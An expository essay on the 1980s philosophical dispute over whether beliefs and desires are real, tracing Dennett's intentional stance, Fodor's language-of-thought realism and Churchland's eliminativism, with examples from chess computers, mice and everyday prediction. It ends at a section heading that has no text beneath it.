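# Intentional realism and instrumentalism: the 1980s dispute over ascribing beliefs and desires

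## Beliefs, desires and the question of whether they are real

Intentional realism and instrumentalism are rival accounts of what makes it true that someone believes or wants something. Philosophers of mind argued over them through the 1980s, and also against the eliminativists, who held the more radical view that, strictly speaking, nobody believes or wants anything. The dispute starts from ordinary events. For example, a woman sees a dark sky and picks up her umbrella on the way to the door. A neighbour who knows that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry could have predicted this without looking inside her head or keeping a log of her habits.

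Philosophers use Bertrand Russell's term *propositional attitudes* for states such as thinking that it will rain and wanting to stay dry. Each pairs an attitude (believing, wanting, fearing, hoping) with a *content*, which English speakers usually give in a "that" clause. The attitude and the content can vary separately, so one person can believe that it will rain while another hopes that it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* lays out the usual account, on which a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. A false belief therefore gives a person reason to change their mind, whereas an unsatisfied desire gives them reason to act, for example by fetching an umbrella to stay dry.

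An *ascription* is a claim that a person, an animal or a machine has a particular belief or desire. *Folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by such ascriptions. Its main principle is that people do what they think will get them what they want, unless they want something else more or something gets in the way. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, you expect Jay to stay at home. People also apply folk psychology to others who are using it, so anyone who knows that you know this about Jay can predict what you expect Jay to do.

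### Aboutness and the substitution test

Beliefs and desires are about things, unlike most of what exists. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define intentionality as "aboutness": a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from the Latin for aiming or pointing and has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena and no physical ones have this feature, and concluded that the mental could not be a species of the physical. By the 1980s only a minority held that view, but the oddity Brentano had noticed remained. Nobody can sit next to a thing that does not exist, yet a person can want a two-ton diamond when there has never been one. Believing in Poseidon is a different state of mind from believing in Santa Claus, though neither exists.

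Analytic philosophers tended to approach the oddity through language. A true sentence usually stays true when one name or description is swapped for another that picks out the same thing. If Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta is his mother, then he married his mother, whether or not he knew it. The swap can fail after a verb of attitude such as "wants". If Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, it does not follow that he wants to marry his mother, and he blinds himself when he learns that he has done so. An ascription therefore has to capture how the thinker conceives of a thing as well as which thing it is. Statements in physics allow the swap. If a stone weighs two kilograms, and the stone is the object your aunt gave you, then the object your aunt gave you weighs two kilograms.

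The test is an imperfect rule of thumb. Substitution also fails in sentences that have nothing to do with minds. For example, eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but there are not necessarily more than seven planets. There is also a sense in which Oedipus does want to marry his mother, since the woman he wants to marry is his mother. Some philosophers hold that the failure of substitution is an illusion, so that "Oedipus wants to marry his mother" is true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* traces this view to Nathan Salmon's 1986 work. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the test to define his terms in 1971. He conceded in a footnote that his approach looked slapdash, and he relied on people agreeing about the cases even where they could not agree on a criterion.

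In the same footnote, Dennett (1971) makes a choice that matters more. Brentano took intentionality to be a feature of mental phenomena themselves, but *Intentional Systems* treats it as a feature of idioms such as "believes that" and "wants to". On this view, someone can study how ascriptions work, and when they are useful, before settling anything about what is in the person's head. A realist will feel that this sets aside the interesting question.

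### Three answers to one question

Nobody in the dispute denied that folk psychology works, up to a point. Even Paul Churchland, its severest critic, granted that the average person explains and predicts the behaviour of others with remarkable success. De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, reconstructs the argument from this success that he thinks both extreme parties have in mind. Folk psychology is a successful theory, and if a theory is successful, it is true, so folk psychology is true. The realist then infers that the beliefs and desires that figure in it exist.

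*Intentional realism* is the view that beliefs and desires are real inner states with content and causal powers. On this view, when a woman reaches for an umbrella, her belief that it will rain is a state inside her that helps to move her arm. Jerry Fodor, the most prominent realist of the period, stipulated what a psychology must say to count as endorsing propositional attitudes such as belief and desire, in a passage that Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) quote and examine in *Staving Off Catastrophe*. It must posit states that can be evaluated as true or false, satisfied or not; the states must have causal powers; and the generalizations implicit in common sense must be largely true of them. These conditions go beyond what is needed to predict that someone will take an umbrella.

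*Eliminativism* is the view that there are no beliefs or desires, because the theory that posits them is false. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, expected a completed neuroscience to replace the theory instead of absorbing it. An eliminativist can accept that the neighbour's forecast came true and still deny that it describes anything in the woman. Eliminativists compare beliefs and desires to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance whose release was once thought to explain burning.

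*Instrumentalism* is the view that successful predictions justify ascribing beliefs and desires to a system, whatever is inside it. An instrumentalist does not infer from this success that the ascriptions are true of the system's inner states. Similarly, a sailor can find his position by treating the stars as points fixed to a great sphere that turns about the earth once a day, and the method works even though there is no such sphere.

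That comparison shows that success alone does not establish realism, but not that success is no evidence for it. Realists answer that good predictions over a wide range of new cases would be a run of miracles if nothing in people corresponded to what we ascribe to them. Astronomers can explain why the imaginary sphere works, since the earth turns and the stars are very far away. Instrumentalists therefore need a similar explanation of why folk psychology works, without relying on inner beliefs. Much of the argument of the 1980s concerns whether anybody had such an explanation. Fodor wrote in 1987 that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

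Whether a thing has beliefs and whether it is useful to say so are separate questions, though they are easily confused. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician went on to give sound advice on protecting a water pump, but few people would conclude from this that lightning has desires. Conversely, a man lying still in a dark room may have many beliefs about Peru, even though ascribing them to him is of no use to an observer.

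Dennett's first example, in 1971, was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable move, given the aims of the game and the information the machine has, and to expect that move. Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether the machine really believes that its queen is in danger, because he had claimed only that one can explain and predict the behaviour of such systems by ascribing beliefs to them, not that they really have beliefs. Calling what one ascribes "belief-analogues" would not change the calculation. He thus separated the question of whether such systems really have beliefs from the question of whether ascribing beliefs helps to predict their behaviour, and left the first unanswered.

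### What the disputants inherited

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had offered a way to avoid inner states altogether. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he treated many mental words as names for dispositions. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, not to describe a hidden episode inside it. Similarly, to say that a woman believes it will rain is to say what she would do in various circumstances, such as take an umbrella, bring in the washing, call off the picnic, or agree if asked. On this view such ascriptions are often plainly true, but they do not report a cause behind the behaviour.

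No belief produces a particular behaviour by itself. A woman who believes it is raining takes her umbrella only if she wants to stay dry; if she liked getting wet, she could hold the same belief and leave the umbrella behind. In Dennett's example, a man stands under a tree. This is a sign that he believes it is raining, provided he wants to stay dry, and a sign that he wants to stay dry, provided he believes the tree will shelter him. If we ask him, his answer is evidence provided he wants to tell us the truth, and so on without end. So no one could define each belief by behaviour alone, without mentioning other mental states.

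According to Dennett, this circle turned W. V. Quine, the leading American philosopher of the previous generation, against talk of belief and desire in science. Quine was also suspicious because substitution fails in sentences about belief, which makes them hard to state in standard logic, while physics can be stated in it easily. Dennett and Haugeland report that Quine and several others declared all theories in intentional terms bankrupt. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine also argued that two ways of translating a foreign speaker could each fit everything the speaker is disposed to say and do, yet disagree about what the speaker means. His thesis of *indeterminacy* was that nothing further then decides between them. If the thesis holds for meaning, it is hard to see why it would not also hold for the content of beliefs, and that would be a problem for a realist who insists that there is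 always one right answer about what somebody believes.

Functionalism gave philosophers a way out of Ryle's circle. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. In 1960 Hilary Putnam drew a comparison with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A table defines the machine by listing, for each state and each symbol it may be reading, what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. The entries for one state mention other states, but the definitions aren't viciously circular because the table defines all the states at once. The table also doesn't specify what the machine is made of. Similarly, a functionalist can say that the belief that it will rain is whatever state dark skies and weather forecasts tend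 to cause and which, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to cause someone to take an umbrella. A brain could contain such a state, and so in principle could something made of other materials.

Functionalism restores inner causes without the non-physical mind that Brentano's conclusion seemed to require, but it leaves two points open. A state's causal role does not obviously determine its content, so one can still ask what makes a state with that role a belief about rain. A system may also have the right overall organization without containing a separate part for each belief we ascribe to it. Dennett, Fodor and Stich all started from some version of functionalism but disagreed on these two points.

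### Dennett, Fodor and Stich, 1971 to 1991

Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs means being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. Jerry Fodor held that having a belief means standing in a computational relation to a sentence-like representation in an inner language of thought. Stephen Stich held that a mature cognitive science should describe mental states by their form and causal role and leave out content, and therefore belief.

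The works that carry most of the argument are these:

- 1971: Dennett, *Intentional Systems*
- 1975: Fodor, *The Language of Thought*
- 1978: Dennett, *Brainstorms*, a collection that includes the 1971 paper
- 1980: Fodor's paper on "methodological solipsism", the policy of explaining mental processes only by what is inside the thinker, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*
- 1981: Dennett, *True Believers*; Churchland, *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*
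- 1983: Stich, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*
- 1987: Dennett, *The Intentional Stance*; Fodor, *Psychosemantics*
- 1988: an exchange between Dennett and his critics over *The Intentional Stance*, in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*
- 1991: Dennett, *Real Patterns*

Fodor gladly accepted the label "realist", but "instrumentalist" was harder to apply to Dennett because the word covers two positions. An instrumentalist may hold that ascriptions of belief are useful and that the question of their truth does not arise or is best left alone, which was roughly Dennett's position on the chess computer in 1971. Or an instrumentalist may hold that many ascriptions are true, and that their truth consists in their predictive success. Dennett took up the word in the late 1970s, and critics held him to it. Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thought much of what Dennett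 said was close to true, if one could rebuild his central notion without the instrumentalism. By 1981 Dennett was defending something much nearer the second position, saying that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view such a system does have beliefs, though Fodor would not accept this account of what having them involves.

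*True Believers* describes two views of belief that Dennett thought people wrongly took to be the only options. On one, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether they have a certain virus, an internal matter about which an observer can make a good guess. On the other, it is like whether they have talent or style, and the answer depends on what you are interested in. Dennett took something from each, holding that belief is perfectly objective but can be discerned only by adopting the predictive strategy. He called this a "milder sort of realism", and by 1987 he regarded his earlier use of "instrumentalism" as "a tactical error". The change of name did not settle much. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he was still complaining of a general conviction that beliefs must be "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees". As late as 2007, the Stanford Encyclopedia of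 Philosophy's *Mental Representation* listed him, with a "perhaps", among the eliminativists.

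## Dennett: having beliefs is being predictable as a rational agent

Dennett changed the name of his view, but from 1971 to 1987 he based it on the same method for predicting what something will do. He introduced the method in *Intentional Systems* by asking how someone playing chess against a computer could work out its next move. He described three approaches, which he called stances.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

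A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the chess computer's moves from the physical state of its parts and the laws of nature. She would have to follow the energy of a keystroke through the circuits until type hit paper and a move appeared. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it a "pointless and herculean labor". People do take the physical stance toward computers when a malfunction is easy to locate. For example, someone who knows nothing about programming can predict that a computer full of flood water will not play chess.

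A player who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical make-up of the parts and assumes that each does its job. If she has the program, she can carry out its instructions herself and work out the machine's move. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, expecting the clock to ring at the time set on the dial without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method works only if nothing is broken. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the predictor has to use physics instead.

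By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player's remaining option was the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so that it will make the most rational move available. The most rational move depends on the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules of chess, and the information the machine has, which may include information about the player. If the program has a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, its best move against her may differ from its best move against somebody else.

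These predictions are risky. The machine may break down, or it may run perfectly but have a design flaw that reasoning about good chess couldn't reveal. The player may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. There may be several equally good moves, or she may be a worse player than the machine and miss the best one. Dennett argued in *True Believers* that the stance is still worth taking, because a typical position allows very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering.

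So the predictor saves effort by assuming more, but each added assumption could be wrong. She can switch stances to suit her purpose, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

### Why the 1971 definition leaves out "really"

Dennett defined an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition relates the system to somebody's strategy for predicting it, so Dennett could leave open whether the system *really* has beliefs.

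Dennett thought that saying, more cautiously, that the computer merely stores information gained no more than talk of "belief-analogues" did. Someone who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses its information only in a very weak sense. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, since it uses that information to choose a move, and this stronger sense is already close to belief.

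Dennett's claims for the chess-playing computer were modest at this stage. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it could do nothing but play chess. He held that people sometimes find it necessary to treat a purely physical system "as if it had beliefs and desires and was rational", and that whether to do so is a practical decision. Anyone may refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer if they are willing to "accept its checkmates".

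Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful wherever there is reason to think that a system is well designed and no practical way to predict it by other means. Suppose explorers land on a planet whose inhabitants are nothing like human beings. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The explorers can work out what is dangerous and what is nourishing for them, ascribe the appropriate beliefs and desires, and predict what they will do. Dennett called this kind of anthropomorphism "conceptually innocent" because the explorers bring only the ideas of rationality, perception and action, and need not assume that the creatures run, sleep or listen.

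Dennett also gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. Everyone expects it to go right. To predict this, we have to suppose that the mouse can reason that there is a cat to the left, that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, and so that it had better not go left. We can ascribe the conditional to the mouse as a belief, or we can instead ascribe a habit of inference that leads straight from "cat to the left" to avoiding the left. The prediction is the same either way, so its success is no evidence about which of these, if either, corresponds to anything in the mouse's brain.

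#### Why not do without beliefs altogether?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to predict behaviour from stimuli and responses, without mentioning what an animal believes. Dennett replied that Skinner's experiments hid the beliefs without removing them. He imagined strapping a mathematician into a box so that he can act only by moving his head. A card reads "How much is seven times five?", one button is marked "35" and another "34", and after a few electric shocks a voice says "Answer now!" The mathematician will press "35" with his forehead. An experimenter can report this as a regularity linking a sound to a head movement, but it holds because the mathematician knows that 35 is the right answer and wants the shocks to stop.

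Dennett proposed a test with a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the law connected stimuli with bodily movements, then after someone moved the bar an inch farther away, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. A behaviourist might answer that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, getting the bar down, and not a set of movements. Dennett thought this failed too, and gave the example of a man who is trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. If the man has learned to pick the line that *is* longer, the illusion should not affect him. But we all expect him to pick the one that *looks* longer, because he believes it is longer.

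These are thought experiments, and Dennett relied on his readers to agree about how they would come out. It is hard to disagree, though, and the thought experiments make a good case that ascribing a belief can capture a regularity that a list of movements misses.

Dennett thought psychologists should not be content with beliefs and desires, because predictions based on them presuppose that people are intelligent without explaining their intelligence. If he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, he would bet on more than nine hundred answering "thirty-five", but he could make much the same bet about any Martians with whom we could converse. The prediction therefore reveals nothing about human psychology in particular. A theorist who calls some event in the brain a "signal" or a "command" also presupposes intelligence, because a signal is no use without something that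 can read it. In Dennett's terms, the theorist takes out a loan of intelligence and must eventually repay it by explaining whatever reads the signal as a mechanism that needs no understanding of its own. Until then, as he put it, the theory has a little man concealed in it.

### The recipe in *True Believers*

Ten years later Dennett set out the intentional strategy in steps. Someone using it first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and then what desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, they predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

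Dennett gave a fairly definite account of which beliefs a system ought to have. His working rule is to ascribe to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. If you sit in a room for an hour, you could easily learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but you will not form a belief about it unless it interests you. We apply the rule quite strictly. Hardly anyone accepts the excuse "I didn't know it was loaded" from someone who was present, sighted and awake while the gun was loaded.

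Dennett argued that a false belief needs a special explanation, and that the explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. One man believes something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is pretty clever. Another man falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool, but he is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett doubted that anybody could count beliefs, but he guessed that if someone could, fewer than a tenth of a person's beliefs would fall outside the working rule.

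For desires, the predictor starts with the obvious ones, including survival, freedom from pain, food and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes to be a means to these. People who can speak also have desires too specific to ascribe to a creature without language, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. They sometimes acquire such desires by having to say what they want, as when a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" Similarly, because speakers constantly have to put their convictions into exact words, it comes to seem obvious that beliefs are rather like sentences stored in the head. Dennett thought that beliefs put into words this way were special cases and a poor model for the rest, a view that bears on his quarrel with Fodor.

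### "All there is to being a true believer"

In 1981 Dennett answered a question he had left open ten years earlier, whether the systems we treat as having beliefs really have them. He thought that any attempt to sort the real believers from the rest would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. He held that being predictable as a rational agent, reliably and in detail, is "all there is to being a true believer". It follows that to believe that it will rain is to be an intentional system whose best interpretation, the one that predicts most, includes the belief that it will rain.

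This seems to count far too many things as believers. Dennett observed that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He excluded the lectern because the strategy gives us no new predictions about it. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the strategy gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

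That reply raises a more serious objection: if having beliefs depends on there being no easier way to predict you, then it depends on how clever the observer is. Dennett took his version of the objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to us. They follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ascribing a belief to anyone. We would then seem to be believers only from the point of view of creatures as limited as ourselves.

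Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by other people, could have placed the order with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that these are all ways of doing one thing, they have overlooked a pattern, just as someone doesn't understand an engine if they fail to see that various devices could serve as its spark plugs.

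He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the route, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

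Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as someone with beliefs. Dennett fixed this by disguising the Earthling as a Martian, but he thought the flaw showed that any beings that observe, theorize and communicate must take the intentional stance toward themselves and one another. Even these Martians would therefore have concepts such as belief, which they fail to apply to us.

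Dennett concluded that we are free to decide whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective matter. This seems a good answer to the charge that belief is in the eye of the beholder. It is a much weaker answer to a realist like Fodor, who can agree that the Martians miss a real pattern and add that inner states with content produce it. The argument shows that there is something objective for ascriptions to describe, but not that fitting the description is all there is to having beliefs.

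Dennett did disagree with the realist about hard cases. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the strategy gives no stable answer about what they believe. A strong realist would say that they still have definite beliefs, which the strategy fails to detect. Dennett held that there is nothing further to detect. Two different sets of ascriptions might also fit one person about equally well, and better than any others. He considered this possibility important in theory but negligible in practice, at least for creatures as complicated as human beings.

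### One everyday notion, two successors

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, Dennett (1981) asked what should become of the everyday notion of belief once science takes it up. The everyday notion both sums up how a person can be expected to act and purports to name an internal state that makes things happen. Dennett proposed to divide these two roles between two theories, in a passage that Peijnenburg (1999) quotes in *Are There Mental Entities?*.

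One successor is *intentional system theory*, which Dennett described as "strictly abstract, idealizing, holistic, instrumentalistic". It concerns what any rational agent with given beliefs and desires would do, regardless of the agent's internal workings. It most resembles game theory, in which a theorist works out a player's best strategy without asking how the player's brain finds it.

The other successor, *sub-personal cognitive psychology*, studies the brain's machinery. The term goes back to a distinction Dennett drew in 1969, which Hornsby (2000) quotes in *Personal and sub-personal*, between "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" and the level of brains and events in the nervous system. The woman with the umbrella thinks it will rain, but no cell in her brain does. Cells can respond only to the physical properties of the signals they receive, not to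 what the signals mean. Sub-personal psychology has to explain how a brain made of such cells usually does what the meanings call for. Dennett suggested that nature has put together a "bag of tricks" that works well enough.

This gives a two-stage reduction, from folk psychology to intentional system theory and then to the brain. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, wanted to use the paper to design artificial collaborators and found the middle stage "rather irrelevant", because a theory of black boxes doesn't help someone who has to build what goes inside them. Dennett had already granted much of this in 1971, when he called intentional theory vacuous as psychology. He thought it was still useful because it specifies the task. A designer has to know what would count as the right move before looking for a mechanism that finds it.

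### Beliefs and centres of gravity

Dennett borrowed two terms from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach to say what sort of things these beliefs are. *Abstracta* are things such as a species or a family's furniture. Peijnenburg explains that we could replace any statement about an abstractum, without loss, with one about ordinary observable things. For example, "The species of wallabies has its home in Australia" is equivalent to "all wallabies descend from ancestors that lived in Australia". *Illata* are things we infer, such as atoms and radio waves. Reichenbach illustrates them with a flock of birds that we know only from shadows on the ground and on a screen. The birds are more than their shadows, and a statement about the birds could be true when the matching statement about the shadows is false.

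Dennett classed the beliefs of intentional system theory as abstracta and the inner states of sub-personal psychology as illata. He thought the beliefs of folk psychology fall somewhere in between. He liked to compare abstracta to centres of gravity. To predict whether a loaded lorry will tip over on a slope, an engineer finds the point at which its weight effectively acts and checks whether a vertical line through it falls between the wheels. Nobody could find this point by taking the lorry apart, because it isn't one of the parts, and a hoop's centre of gravity lies in empty air. If a centre of gravity can be said to exist, it exists because of a way of calculating, but an engineer can still be wrong about where it is.

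Comparing beliefs to centres of gravity explains how a statement about belief could be objectively true without referring to anything inside the head. The comparison is inexact, because a lorry's weight distribution fixes a single centre of gravity, whereas Dennett allowed that two interpretations might fit a person equally well. Peijnenburg objects that beliefs are interesting because they are both abstract and concrete, and that Dennett lost sight of this by assigning the abstract half to one theory and the concrete half to another.

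Philosophers also disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real. Dennett later quoted the philosopher Fred Dretske as saying, "I am a realist about centers of gravity". Dretske's reason was that the earth's combined pull on the moon really does act through a point. Another critic, Peter Smith, thought that centres of gravity were useful fictions. Each believed he was correcting Dennett, so comparing beliefs to centres of gravity cannot by itself settle to what extent beliefs are real.

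### From "as if" to a sort of realism

Dennett's wording became more realist between 1971, when he wrote of "as if", and 1987, when he retreated from the word "instrumentalism", though the change was not steady. In *True Believers* he admitted that he had sometimes invited the reading on which belief depends on the observer, and he now wanted to discourage it. Yet in the same year he still called pure intentional theory "instrumentalistic". By 1987 he described himself as a sort of realist and Fodor as a Realist with a capital R, because Fodor expected the inner causes of behaviour to divide up in roughly the way that talk of beliefs and desires divides them. *Precis of the intentional stance*, his summary of the book for its critics, claims that his analysis "grounds a theory of the mind and its relation to the body", which is a much stronger claim than that ascribing beliefs is a convenient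 method for beating a computer at chess.

### The case for the view

The best argument for Dennett's account starts from how little people need to know in order to ascribe beliefs correctly. Nobody has ever looked into a neighbour's brain to find out whether she thinks it will rain. If neuroscientists announced tomorrow that there is nothing sentence-like in there, it would be odd to conclude that she had never thought so. On Dennett's account we would have nothing to take back, because we never made a claim about the mechanism. His account also applies in the same way to people, mice, chess computers and creatures on other planets, which differ in how much the strategy can predict about them. (It applies to thermostats as well, which many readers have counted against it.)

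It also explains why one way of talking works for things with such different insides. Anything that has survived for long in a dangerous world, or that engineers have built to do a job well, will mostly do what is appropriate in its circumstances. Many mechanisms could produce this behavior, and we seldom need to know which one is at work to predict what the thing will do next. The strategy can therefore give us predictions far beyond those of any detailed science. Dennett imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB. We could predict the emergency meeting, the suspension, the news conference, the editorials and the letters to the editors, but no practical extension of physics or biology would let us predict any of them. All this depends on evolution having made us fairly rational, an assumption that critics attacked heavily.

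Dennett conceded that the appeal to evolution is "strikingly uninformative", because it explains why we can expect people to behave sensibly but not how their brains manage it. A Skinnerian would answer by citing past rewards. A more popular answer in 1981 was that each belief we can usefully ascribe has its own brain state, with parts that correspond to the words of the sentence we would use to state it. Dennett insisted that this was a separate empirical claim. He thought the pattern in people's behaviour was beyond serious doubt, but it did not follow that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it.

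Dennett even expected some loose version of the inner-sentence hypothesis to prove correct. When engineers try to extend a system slightly, say by having it recognize ten percent more words, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude and soon exceeds the capacity of the largest machines. The brain is finite and somehow avoids this, so it must represent things in an economical and extendable way, and human language was the only known model of such a system. Dennett summed up the argument as "what else could it be?" He thought this was a good enough reason to pursue the hypothesis, but he added in a note that every model of the kind proposed so far had run into the same growth in complexity.

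## Fodor: beliefs are relations to sentences in a language of thought

The success of folk psychology impressed Fodor as much as it did Dennett. Fodor's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes from *Psychosemantics* (1987), is a telephone call. A stranger phones Fodor's office in New York and invites him to lecture in Arizona the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and names his flight. They say nothing more, but when he gets off the plane days later, the stranger is waiting for him. Fodor thought that if he weren't on the plane, the airline would more likely be at fault than folk psychology.

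Dennett explained successes like this by appealing to people's rationality and left the mechanism to another science. Fodor thought the mechanism was a large part of what needed explaining. He proposed that whatever in his head connected a promise on the telephone with a trip to the airport days later had the structure of a sentence.

### What Fodor's realism requires

*Psychosemantics* sets three conditions for endorsing propositional attitudes. In the case of Jay, who stays at home because he thinks Sally will be at the party, some state of his must be true if Sally goes and false if she doesn't. The same state must help keep him at home, and people who are in it and want to avoid Sally must mostly stay away from the party. Fodor did not argue for these conditions, which he found intuitively plausible, and he thought it "vulgar" to squabble with readers who had other intuitions.

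Fodor used "vindicating" common sense to mean showing that a respectable science could posit states like these. Jones and colleagues ask why science should matter here, since no science mentions comfortable chairs or Picasso prints and nobody doubts that they exist. They answer on Fodor's behalf that we ascribe beliefs to explain behaviour by its causes. We still call some people phlegmatic, although we no longer think that an excess of phlegm makes them so. If we went on ascribing beliefs only in that way, after giving up the causal explanations, Fodor would probably not think the existence of beliefs worth arguing about.

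Fodor suspected that our everyday ways of telling one belief from another were "so vague and pragmatic" that psychologists might not be able to use them. His realism allowed psychologists to sort mental states differently, but it required that a single state have both content and causal powers. He took beliefs to be working parts of the mind's machinery, whereas for Dennett they need not be parts at all, just as a lorry's centre of gravity is not one of its parts.

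### Why the object of a belief should be a sentence

In "Propositional Attitudes" (1978), Fodor asked what any account of belief and desire has to get right before anyone looks at the details of psychology. Protevi (2016), in notes for a class on the paper, lists five conditions, which come to roughly this:

1. Attitudes are relations. "Believes that it will rain" works like "owns a dog", which connects a person with something else, and not like "is bald".
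2. Verbs of attitude run parallel to verbs of saying. A person can say that the match is off, and can believe or doubt the same thing.
3. Substitution fails. Somebody can think the evening star beautiful and the morning star ugly, though both are the planet Venus.
4. What people believe has logical form, as sentences built with "if" and "and" do.
5. The account must fit what psychologists discover about mental processes.

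Sentences are good candidates for the things to which attitudes relate us. "The evening star is beautiful" and "The morning star is beautiful" are different sentences, so a person can accept one and reject the other. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed that to believe something is to be related to a sentence of one's own language, roughly by being disposed to utter it. Fodor agreed that beliefs are relations to sentences, but he thought a disposition to utter them was not enough. A belief also affects a person's other mental states, so Carnap's theory would need to give the sentence a causal role in the person's thinking. Fodor also argued that the sentences can't all belong to a spoken language, because animals seem to have beliefs but speak no language, and children seem to need beliefs in order to learn their first language.

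Fodor kept the view that beliefs are relations to sentences, but he took the sentences to be formulas in an internal system of representation, the *language of thought* or Mentalese, rather than in English or any other spoken language. He accepted that a believer is also related to a proposition, the abstract content that an English sentence and its French translation share. But an abstract thing cannot cause anybody to pick up an umbrella. Fodor thought that a person can be related to a proposition only by having a physical inscription in the head that expresses it.

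This gives the *representational theory of mind*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states for belief as follows:

X believes that p if and only if, for some mental representation S, X believes\* S and S means that p.

The asterisk marks a relation between the thinker and the representation itself. To believe\* a representation is to have it play a certain causal role, for instance serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action. Fodor left it to psychologists to discover which role. Philosophers often use Stephen Schiffer's picture of a "belief box" and a "desire box" as a placeholder for these roles. If one woman believes that it will rain and another hopes that it will, they have the same formula in different boxes. The belief gets its content from the formula and is true if the formula is true. Thinking,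 on this theory, is a series of such formulas in which earlier ones cause later ones. Fodor applied the theory only to attitudes that play a causal role in an episode of thinking. He needed this restriction to handle Dennett's example of a chess program that "wants" to get its queen out early.

So far, S could be a picture or a map. Egan (1991) separates two claims that Fodor makes in the appendix to *Psychosemantics*: attitudes are relations to tokens that carry meaning, and these tokens are quasi-linguistic, with parts arranged as the parts of a sentence are. Beliefs often involve negation or disjunction, which are hard to express in maps and pictures. A map can show a bridge, but no map is the negation of that map, and it is hard to see how one could draw the thought that either the bridge is closed or the ferry is late. Fodor did allow that mental images might work alongside the inner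 sentences.

People don't find these sentences by introspection. The words that run through a person's mind are usually in English or whatever language she speaks, whereas Fodor supposed that all human beings share the inner code. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the claim is that a scientist could accurately describe the brain, at a high level of abstraction, as encoding the sentences of a formal language. The sentences could be patterns in neurons, just as an English sentence can be written in ink, carved in stone, or encoded in the positions of a row of switches.

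### One inference, step by step

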